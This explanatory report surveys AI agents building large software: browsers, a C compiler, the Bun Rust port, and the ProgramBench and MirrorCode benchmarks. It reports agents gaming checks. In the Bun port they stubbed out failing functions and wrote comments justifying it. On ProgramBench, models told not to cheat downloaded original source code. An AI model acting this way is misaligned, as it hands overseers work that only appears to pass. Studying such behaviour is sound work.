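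The agent may use general libraries, such as those that decode images, but it has to write anything specific to browsers itself, including the JavaScript engine. It may not copy code from existing browsers, and it must record every source it consults. It can run Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, as a test oracle. The agent writes a test, sees what Chromium does with it and makes SWB do the same. Rašić reports that SWB places all 2,745 elements on a BBC page within 2 pixels of where Chromium puts them.

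After seven weeks he was using SWB for everyday reading and for opening links without leaving cookies behind, since it stores nothing on disk. It runs JavaScript but works poorly with complex web applications, which rely on a huge number of browser functions. He expects adding most of these to be "a really long slog". SWB runs only on Linux. The project used spare capacity on his $100-a-month subscription, and he estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at per-token prices. He reported the results himself, but the code is public and anyone can try the sites on his list.

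Rašić also breaks down his line count: about 400,000 lines for the browser, 500,000 for its tests, 130,000 for its tooling and 60,000 for its documentation. SWB therefore has about 400,000 lines or 1.09 million, depending on whether the count includes everything or only the browser's own code.

### Who planned and who designed

Rašić stepped in once. In the first days, Claude ran many sub-agents in parallel, and they edited the same files. Claude spent much of its time resolving conflicts and used up tokens very fast. He told it to work on one feature at a time with one agent at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since. He calls this a project management decision rather than a technical one, but deciding how to divide the work is part of planning. Lin had seen a similar weakness in older models the previous winter.

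Once a person had decided how to organise the agents, the agents planned a great deal of the work themselves. Lin's planner agents divided the browser so well that most commits did not conflict, and Claude turned a list of websites into seven weeks of development. The web standards made this easier because they already divide a browser into HTML, the DOM, CSS and JavaScript. The agents were worse at setting priorities. Lin found them working on features that pages rarely use, and he had to tell them explicitly that speed mattered.

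There is less evidence on design, and for FastRender it is mostly unfavourable. Lin wrote that the architecture of his first version, a simple browser without JavaScript, was "unfit to evolve into a full browser". He blames the specification, but much of a software architect's job is leaving room for obvious next steps, such as running scripts. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. The code was badly broken at first, but they had it mostly working again within days, and it compiled much faster than before. Agents could therefore carry out a major redesign, though Lin does not say whether they or he proposed it.

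Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who posts as polyglotfacto, found a more specific fault in the loop FastRender uses to run tasks. A browser takes tasks from a queue, and after each one it has to run any small follow-up jobs that scripts have created. A comment in FastRender's code described redrawing the screen as separate from ordinary tasks, but Terzian points out that the standard defines it as another task, which needs the same follow-up step. He wrote that the design of this loop "makes zero sense". He thinks people must write the architecture at every level of detail, and that unsupervised agents cannot produce a browser or any other complex software.

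SWB is evidence against that last claim, because it displays the sites its owner reads even though nobody supervised its design. Newer models, the comparison with Chromium and the slower way of working may all have helped. It is less clear whether the design is good, since Rašić does not know Rust and has never looked at the code. He has had no maintenance problems so far, but seven weeks is a short trial.

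### "From scratch" when older browsers are public

The three projects had different rules about outside code. Lin would accept libraries that other major browsers use, Rašić rules out anything specific to browsers, and embedding-shapes allowed only what comes with the operating system. Anyone can check whether a project follows its rule by reading its list of dependencies.

Neither a list of dependencies nor SWB's record of sources can show what a model learned in training. The source code of Chromium, Firefox and Servo has been public for years, and a model trained on it could reproduce the structure of an engine without importing any of their code. The browsers rank with the C compiler built by Claude agents in novelty, because a sound design in any of these projects could be one that the model had already seen.

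## The C compiler built by Claude agents and the rewrite of Bun

Two other projects of 2026 gave agents a much clearer way to check their work than Cursor's browser project had. In February, Nicholas Carlini published a C compiler that Claude agents had written from scratch. In July, Jarred Sumner described how Claude agents had translated Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Both men work for Anthropic, which sells the agents, but the code of both projects is public.

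### What a compiler does and why it suits agents

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can execute. For C, this happens in stages. A preprocessor pastes in header files, which declare functions defined elsewhere. A parser turns the text into a tree. The compiler converts the tree into an intermediate representation, a simplified form not tied to any one processor, and rewrites it to run faster. A code generator then produces instructions for a particular type of processor. An assembler puts the instructions into binary form, and a linker joins the pieces into one program.

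Mistakes in a compiler are serious because one wrong rule can make a correct program faulty without warning. Even so, compilers suit agents well. A written standard defines C, textbooks have covered compiler design for decades, and the source code of several good compilers is public. There are also large conformance test suites, such as the "torture tests" for GCC, the free compiler that builds much of the world's Linux software.

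Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and its C compiler, Clang, gives another reason in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He thinks compilers are unusually easy for people and models to learn because engineers divide them into clear layers with consistent names, and because a compiled program either works or doesn't.

### Sixteen agents without a planner

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust that used no outside libraries, was compatible with GCC and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled FFmpeg, the database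 PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

A simple harness ran each agent in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. A new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the project. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its code with the others' changes and deleted the file.

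No agent acted as planner, and each usually took the most obvious next problem. Lin's agents had stalled under a similar arrangement. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, which may have helped, but the tests probably mattered more. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one, which removed much of the need for a planner.

Carlini also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. Long test output fills the context window, so his harness printed a few lines and put the rest in a log. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered all the tests.

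### How GCC divided the kernel into smaller problems

This arrangement failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one huge task that either works or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. A compiler translates the kernel's source files one at a time, so two compilers can share the job. His new test script compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

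Suppose Claude's compiler had translated 100 files and the kernel crashed. If switching 50 of them to GCC stopped the crash, the fault involved at least one of those 50, and repeating the step would narrow it down further. This let each agent work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, and finding those pairs required another search method.

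The agents were stuck until Carlini wrote this script, which worked only because a correct C compiler already existed. Agents writing the first compiler for a new language would have no reference compiler to compare theirs with.

### What the compiler could not do

Carlini listed the main faults himself. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Claude's assembler and linker still had bugs, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The compiler failed to compile some projects, and the programs it did produce were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini called the quality of the compiler's Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near an expert's.

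Towards the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes and tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations. He did not fully succeed, and new features and bug fixes still often broke other things. This may be a sign of weak design, because a change to one part of a well-divided program should rarely break another. It may also mean that Opus 4.6 could not keep track of enough of the program at once. Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. That limit had risen quickly, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

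The best-known complaint was that some users could not compile a far smaller program, the "hello world" example in the compiler's instructions, which prints one line of text. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the error to stddef.h, a header file that normally comes with the compiler. Claude's compiler relied on GCC's copy and looked for it in a fixed list of folders, which covered GCC versions 10 to 14. On newer systems such as Fedora 43, which has GCC 15, it could not find the header and stopped.

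The example therefore worked on machines with an older GCC, and the fault was in finding files rather than in translating C. Clang's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* shows that Clang, an established compiler, gives a very similar "hello world" error if a user runs its inner program directly. Clang normally avoids the error because its driver, a separate part of the compiler, supplies the right locations. figitaki proposed adding the folders for GCC 15 and 16, but acknowledged that getting the location from GCC would be more robust. Other users soon named systems where the longer list would still fail. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

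### Lattner's review

Anthropic published the compiler's full history, so Lattner could see how the design developed. The first major commit contained the basic architecture, which followed the classic stages of a compiler. He was impressed by the design documents for the main parts and by how well the agents had kept those parts consistent with one another. He compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

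Much of the design follows convention, and Lattner recognised many of its details from his own work. The intermediate representation has an instruction called GetElementPtr, which computes where an item sits inside a larger block of data, and the compiler has a step called Mem2Reg, which moves variables out of memory. LLVM has both, under the same names. Carlini had settled part of the design in advance by asking for a representation in static single assignment form, in which each variable receives a value only once. LLVM usually produces that form with Mem2Reg.

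Lattner concludes that Claude's training data included the code of LLVM and GCC, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. He doesn't measure how closely the new compiler resembles them, and he doesn't object to the resemblance, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. In software, that term usually means the programmers never saw the original code, which would not be true of a model trained on it.

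Lattner mainly criticizes several design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests, where a human engineer would have built something general. He expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and he thinks the bugs users reported support this. The fixed list of header folders is a small example of the problem he describes. It would pass every test on a machine with GCC 14, but it fails with the next version of GCC.

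Lattner therefore distinguishes implementation from design. Implementation means building something people already know how to build. Agents are good at it because they can measure their progress by whether the program compiles, the tests pass and the output gets faster. Design means deciding what should exist and inventing the abstractions for it, and a new idea has no existing test suite. Compilers advanced through new intermediate representations and new ways to optimise programs, and he saw nothing new of that kind in this compiler.

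By that standard, most human programmers don't design either, since most people who write a compiler also follow the textbook. Choosing a known structure and keeping to it over 100,000 lines is software architecture in the ordinary sense, and the agents did that reasonably well. We can't tell from the compiler how they would manage where no standard structure exists. shbhmrzd (2026), a blogger who tested the compiler against GCC, described a public split between people who called it a great feat and people who called a C compiler a "solved problem" with endless training data. These views are compatible, because the agents reproduced a well-known kind of program, but at a size that the previous model had not managed.

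### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Lattner expects agents to take over rewrites and translations in particular, because this work is laborious but rarely requires new ideas. The port of Bun was a large test of that idea. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and includes tools for installing packages, combining files and running tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

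Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, lists the resulting bugs: code that used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Rust prevents most of these errors by rejecting the code at compile time or by releasing the memory automatically.

Sumner chose to keep Bun's design and wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical conversion of the Zig code, so that people who knew the old version could maintain the new one. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reported in May that the architecture, data structures and outside libraries stayed the same. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then examined every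 field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to stay valid, which Zig programmers track themselves.

The agents also had to solve one design problem. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 packages, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't let two crates depend on each other, but some parts of Bun depended on each other. One group of agents worked out where the shared code should go, and another moved it. Sumner had set the goal, and the compiler could confirm that no circular dependencies remained, but the agents couldn't copy the new arrangement from the Zig version.

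The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May, using an early version of Claude Fable 5 and up to 64 agents at once. Based on Bun's published figures, the tokens would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He thinks the realistic alternative was to never do the rewrite and keep fixing the memory bugs one at a time.

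### How Sumner checked a million lines

In each workflow, one agent wrote code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. In one case, the new code handed a data channel to an outside library, which would close it a moment later, after Rust had already released the memory. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the fault before the merge.

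Once the agents had converted every file, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents by crate. The agents had been told to make everything compile, and at one point they took this too literally and replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours without him repairing the code by hand.

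Bun's test suite was the most important check. It is written in TypeScript and tests what Bun does rather than how its code works, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, it contains 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) reported that, a few days before the merge, Sumner had said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out." He merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on every platform.

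According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out edits. An edit could be legitimate. For example, one test required Bun to stop with an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory per level and could read the whole file.

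### What happened after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four cases.

| In the Zig version | In the Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in check also updated a list, in every build | The released program left out the check, and the update with it | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
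| A conversion ignored a leftover byte | The conversion stopped the program | Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes |
| Storage for long file names grew in blocks of 2,048 | An agent left a placeholder value of 64 | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and large projects hit it |
| Bun replaced colour codes before inserting text | Bun replaced them afterwards | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

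All four bugs got past the reviewers and the full test suite. The live-reloading bug affected only the released program, because the version developers use for debugging still ran the check. The placeholder affected only projects with an enormous number of files. Even a conformance suite with more than a million checks can confirm only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

The port was in serious use before its official release. Sumner reports that Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and that startup became 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed the switch otherwise. In July, Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, had found that the old version kept waiting for dead database connections after a paused machine restarted. The Rust version didn't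 have this problem, but a separate repair may have fixed it, since a faithful translation would normally keep such a fault.

The translation took 11 days, but making it ready for general release took another three months. Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July, and it arrived on 20 August after several more missed dates. Piirainen listed those dates just before the release in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. He also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests and, in one month, 15,800 commits from the project's own bot compared with 790 from Sumner.

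The release post *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory use fell by up to 35% and that the team fixed over 2,900 issues. These figures cover everything since version 1.3, including a change in how Bun allocates memory, so they don't isolate the effect of the port. In Sumner's own comparison, which comes closer to isolating that effect, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust version. Two later updates, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 202 and 166 more issues. Active projects always have such lists of fixes, and these don't separate faults that the port introduced from older ones.

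### What people contributed

Carlini chose the goal and some of the design, wrote the loop and the system for claiming tasks, and found or built the tests. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He also had some agents specialise, with one removing duplicate code and another criticising the structure of the program. He writes that most of his effort went into this environment. *CCC vs GCC (2026)*, an independent test of the compiler, omits much of this work when it describes the human role as guiding the process by writing test cases. The $20,000 doesn't cover Carlini's work or the attempts with earlier models, which may have taught him what the harness needed.

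Humans contributed more to the Bun rewrite, mostly before the 11 days began. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version, and the test suite already existed. During the port, he decided to convert everything at once, tried the method on three files first and watched the workflows most of the time. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions. He also read much of the new code alongside the old code.

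The agents wrote nearly all the code in both projects, but the compiler is better evidence of their ability to design software, because they had to turn a short list of requirements into a complete program, even if they followed a familiar pattern. In the port, they could take almost all of the structure from the old program. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison (2026) quoted on the day of the merge, concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. If he is right, the parts that remain hard to replace are the design and the tests, which Bun's developers had made before the port began.

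## ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

ProgramBench gives an agent only a working copy of a program and its user documentation. Unlike the Claude agents that translated Bun, the agent doesn't get the original source code or tests. It also chooses the language, files and data structures, so Yang and colleagues regard the benchmark as a test of software design as well as programming.

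### How a program becomes a task

The team looked for public projects written in compiled languages, whose programs usually run without their source code. *SpecFirst* (2026), a later study that used all 200 tasks, counts 107 programs in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, and one each in Java and Haskell. The programs range from a screensaver and simple file tools to FFmpeg, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median is 8,635, and the largest has 2.7 million.

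An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared each task. It worked out how to compile the project, wrote the hidden tests, and then removed the source code and any notes on how the program works.

At first, the team compiled each program and deleted its source code in the same container, an isolated software environment. The agent that cleaned up often missed build files, which the agents attempting the task then found. The team therefore switched to copying only the finished program into a fresh container, with file permissions that let an agent run the program but not read its contents. This blocks decompilers, which turn a program back into source code. The team also deleted the project's edit history, because old commit messages could identify the project.

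The agent then has to find out what the program does. To rebuild jq, a tool that extracts data from JSON files, it can read the manual, give jq a small file, ask for one field and see what jq prints. It can also try a damaged file to see the error message. Choosing what to try is a large part of the job. The four models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions on the original program.

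### How an agent wrote 248,853 tests

Each test runs a program on some input and checks what it prints, whether it reports an error or which files it creates. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data and confirms that zstd accepts the result as intact. It then changes one byte in the middle and checks that zstd detects the damage. The test doesn't depend on the source code, so a rebuilt zstd can pass it in any language and with any internal structure.

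A single request for a full set of tests produced about 28 per program, and six specialised requests produced about 52. The agent produced far more when it measured which lines of the original program its tests had run, then wrote tests for the lines they had missed. This gave a median of 770 tests per program and 248,853 in total. About a fifth came from the projects' own test suites.

Many of the agent's first tests were weak. A test that checks only whether the program exits without an error, for example, will pass a program that does nothing. An automatic checker flagged such tests and the agent rewrote them, which cut the share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The team then ran every test on the original program and on the dummy, and discarded any test that the original did not pass every time or that the dummy passed.

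On average, the final tests run 79.7% of the original program's lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage is lower for some big programs, and only 46.7% for FFmpeg. An agent's copy of FFmpeg could therefore pass every test and still lack large parts of the original. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a very slow copy can pass every test.

### Nine models and no complete rebuild

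In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results for nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None fully resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, almost resolving six tasks (3%). Only three of the nine models almost resolved at least one.

The average share of tests passed shows more progress. Opus 4.7 passed 51.2% and Opus 4.6 passed 52.0%. The team also gave each program a difficulty score based on its size and on how many outside libraries it needs to run:

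difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of libraries) − 2

The smallest program, with 212 lines and three libraries, has a difficulty score of 0.93. Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on the 28 easy programs (scores below 2), 52.1% on the 143 medium ones and 25.0% on the 29 hard ones (scores of 4 or more).

The limits on time and steps explain little of this, because the agent chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. Stopping may have been poor planning, since the agents could have kept comparing their programs with the original, but longer runs did only slightly better. The correlation between the number of model calls and the share of tests passed was 0.27. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take people days, weeks or even months, although they did not test any people. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task. MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, allows much larger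 budgets, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes one run that cost $2,600.

### Why 99.5% per test is not enough

A program with hundreds of tests is very hard to resolve fully, even for an agent that gets almost everything right. Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of passing each of *n* tests, and that the tests are independent of one another. Then:

chance of passing all the tests = *pⁿ*

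The median program has *n* = 770 tests. If the agent's chance of passing each test, *p*, is 99.9%, it has about a 46% chance of passing them all. If *p* is 99.5%, that chance falls to about 2%, although the agent fails only about four tests on average. The agent would still "almost resolve" nearly every such program, since the 95% threshold allows 38 failures. With *p* at 99.9%, the chance of passing every test is about 80% for the program with the fewest tests (224) and practically zero for the one with the most (14,645).

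Many real tests use the same code, so their results are not independent. If a rebuilt program misreads one option, every test that uses that option may fail. For the same average pass rate, this clustering makes a perfect score more likely. If the 770 tests were split into 77 groups of ten, and the tests in each group always passed or failed together, an agent with a 99.5% chance of passing each group would pass all 770 tests about 68% of the time.

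The tests also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. An agent can pass 769 easy tests every time and still never resolve the program if the last test checks something the agent never tries. The formula therefore shows how small errors add up, but it cannot predict a real score.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark of web products, shows a similar gap. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The benchmark has 544 plans for 17 products, an average of 32 each. If each plan passed or failed independently, a 98% pass rate would give a fully working product about 52% of the time. A figure as high as 65% would be expected if failures cluster in the same builds.

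### Whether anyone could pass every test

In response to the zero scores in May, the LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argued that the benchmark is impossible because the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could test obscure behaviour that nobody would find by running the program.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated this. They checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or command missing from the program's documentation. An agent can also run any tested input on the original program and see the correct output. They think that having to come up with those inputs is part of what makes the benchmark difficult, but doesn't make it impossible.

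That is a good reply to the claim that the answers are unavailable, but an agent can't try nearly all the possible combinations of options and inputs. Passing a test that is fair in principle can therefore still depend on a lucky guess. Without results from human programmers, nobody knows how high a careful person would score.

*ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks that Vetto built on the same idea, adds checks for fairness, duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat. Duplicate tests mostly affect partial scores, because they count the same behaviour several times. They hardly affect whether a program is fully resolved, since an agent that passes one copy will normally pass the others.

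### From six programs to 141

The first complete rebuild came within a week of the paper. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at each of its two highest reasoning settings, which let a model reason at greater length before it acts. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. SuanNi identifies the program in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* as cmatrix, a screensaver that imitates the falling text from *The Matrix*. Its difficulty score of 1.8 puts it in the easy group.

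The next day, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 at its highest setting as fully resolving one program (0.5%) and almost resolving 27 (13.5%). Part of the jump from six almost resolved programs to 27 may come from the setting, because Yang and colleagues had run every model on its default. But Lieret wrote that GPT-5.5 clearly beat Opus 4.7 when both used the highest setting.

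By October 2026, a leaderboard snapshot showed that Claude Opus 5.5 had almost resolved 141 programs, or 70.5% of the tasks. This figure is provisional. Copies of the leaderboard give different counts of the programs the model fully resolved, and as the arithmetic above shows, that count could be very different from 141.

Scores from other sources can be hard to compare with these. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, listed a best score of 4.3% in late August, but on a set of 100 tasks. A single run can't solve 4.3 tasks, so the number must be an average or a different measure. Some studies also change the harness. *Relic* (2026), for example, uses a separate program that checks each action GPT-5.6 proposes and can refuse it.

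*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% for Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench. In a fallback, the model's safeguards refuse the request or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a score published under Fable 5's name may be partly or wholly Opus 4.8's.

Even if the October figure is right, better general ability may not explain all of the rise. Yang and colleagues point out that their method can also produce training tasks, and Vetto recommends training on such tasks because their hundreds of tests give a model credit for partial progress. A model trained this way would become skilled at rebuilding command-line programs, but that skill might not carry over to other kinds of software.

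### Looking up the source and remembering it

Yang and colleagues blocked internet access because agents used it to find the answer. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that it was rebuilding tui-journal, a journal program, and downloaded the source code from GitHub.

The team later gave four models internet access, told them not to cheat, and had nine AI judges read the record of each run. A majority of the judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, 79% to 95% of the flagged runs involved looking up source code.

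These rates are uncertain because the judges often disagreed. For example, while rebuilding handlr, a tool that sets default applications, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several libraries that handlr uses, but not the source code of handlr itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Blocking the internet avoids most such disagreements, although Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, notes that the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the benchmark without internet access.

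The team reran the benchmark and required each solution to be in a different programming language from the original program, so that any source code memorized in training would be less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse. All three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed.

The new rule affected some models much more than others. The originals are in compiled languages, so any solution in Python satisfies it. GPT 5.4 had chosen Python in 79% of its normal runs, while Opus 4.7 had chosen it in only 14% and preferred Rust and Go, the languages of most of the originals. The Opus models therefore had to change more to follow the rule. They may have lost the help of remembered code, or they may be less good at the languages they had to use instead. Yang and colleagues think the GPT models gained because models are bad at choosing the language that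 suits them.

Changing the programming language does not rule out recall either, since a model can translate code it remembers, as Lattner thought Claude had done for its C compiler. But recall may be harder when a model has to start from a program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to answer when asked what B is.

### Writing the whole program in one step

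The team also replayed each agent's edits to see how its program grew. The table shows the four models they studied most closely.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Share of final code written in the largest edit (median) | Changes to existing files per run (mean) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 67% | 3.3 | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 44% | 18.3 | $27.09 |
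| GPT 5.4 | 38.3% | 96% or 100% (the paper gives both) | 1.2 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 53% | 10.1 | $1.51 |

GPT 5.4 typically used 17 commands. It ran the original program a few times, wrote nearly all of its own version in one step and submitted it soon afterwards. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 typically used 868 commands and kept returning to its earlier code.

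GPT 5.4 may still have planned the program in its reasoning, but it left itself little chance to revise the plan. Each further comparison with the original could have revealed a mistake.

Even so, the models that revised more did not always score higher. GPT 5.4 passed slightly more tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which built its programs gradually, and Opus 4.7 passed more than Sonnet 4.6 while making far fewer changes. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT 5.4 would have scored higher by working more gradually. The way it worked may also partly reflect its default settings.

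### Shorter programs in fewer files

Yang and colleagues compared the design of the agents' programs with that of the originals, using only solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests so that both programs did roughly the same things. That left 207 runs on 88 tasks. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. In 67% of these runs, the agent's program also had fewer levels of folders than the original.

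The agents wrote far fewer functions (named blocks of code) than the original programs contained. Solutions by Opus 4.7 had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals. Its functions were only slightly longer, at 29 lines on average compared with 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest difference in length, at 42 lines compared with 26.

Some of the difference in size has nothing to do with design. A program that fails up to a quarter of its tests may lack features, including some that no test covers. The agents also often rewrote C programs in higher-level languages, and a language like Python usually needs fewer lines than C for the same job. Solutions to C and C++ tasks were about a fifth as long as the originals, compared with about half for Rust tasks.

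### Whether flat code is bad design

Yang and colleagues read these results as a sign that models make weaker architectural decisions than people do. The measurements show that the agents' designs differ from human ones, but showing that they are worse requires further argument.

The agents had good reasons to keep their code simple. Their task was to reproduce the original programs' behaviour exactly, and they earned no credit for code that someone else could extend. The originals had a median age of 7.9 years and 22 contributors. People who share a project for that long need clear boundaries between its parts, but an agent working alone for a few hours does not. For a small tool, three files may be the better design because there is less to read and there are fewer connections to follow.

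Carlini's compiler also suggests that the task affects how agents structure a program. His agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models in ProgramBench, and still produced the conventional, consistent design that Lattner described. But Carlini had guided that design, so we can't tell from the compiler what the model would have chosen by itself.

It would be more worrying if agents also wrote flat code when they knew that the program had to last. An experimenter could give the same tasks to two groups of agents and tell only one group that another programmer will add features later. If the informed group's programs were just as flat, that would point to a lack of skill or a fixed habit. Maintenance tests such as *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which measures how agents' code degrades over repeated changes, could examine whether flat code is harder to change.

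No one seems to have published a repeat of the structural analysis on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or other newer models, so the findings describe the models of spring 2026. They also come mostly from smaller programs, because few solutions to the larger ones passed 75% of their tests. We could learn much more from a repeat now. If Opus 5.5 almost resolves 141 programs, at least 113 of them must be medium or hard, since only 28 are easy. Many of those original programs are large enough that how an agent divides the code would matter.

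## MirrorCode: large budgets and a check for memorised code

On MirrorCode, as on ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. In early results, Claude Opus 4.7 fully resolved none of ProgramBench's 200 programs in May 2026, but had a 56% solve rate on MirrorCode in June. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, developed MirrorCode with METR, which also funded the work, according to METR's short notice of the project, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026).

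### Tests the agent can run while it works

The 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* all run from the command line. They range from small Unix utilities to cryptography tools and interpreters, which run code in another programming language. The agent gets documentation, example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, so it can't download the source code or any outside libraries.

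Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from its own test suite, real-world data and language models. To pass a test, the agent's version must print exactly what the original prints, including any error message, so a single missing space fails the test. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes every test.

The agent can see 66% of the tests on average, and it has a tool that scores its code on them without ending the session. The rest are hidden to stop the agent from passing by storing the correct answers to the visible tests in a table. Epoch AI also scores each program in a separate container that has no copy of the original, so the agent's code can't pass by running the original. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current harness.

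A ProgramBench agent gets no tests, so it has to guess which inputs matter and has no score to show that its copy is incomplete. On MirrorCode, a failing test gives the agent an input to study and a reason to continue. Tom Adamczewski, the Epoch AI engineer who led the coding work, made a similar point in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* He thinks agents can keep working for many times the length of their context window because a precise specification lets them judge their own progress.

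The visible tests make MirrorCode a better test of whether an agent can build a large program, but a weaker test of planning. An agent with a list of failing tests has less to plan because the list shows what still needs work, as it did for the agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler. The hidden tests come from the same pool as the visible ones, so an agent that handles the visible tests properly has probably seen most of the behaviour the hidden ones check.

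### Rebuilding gotree in 14 hours

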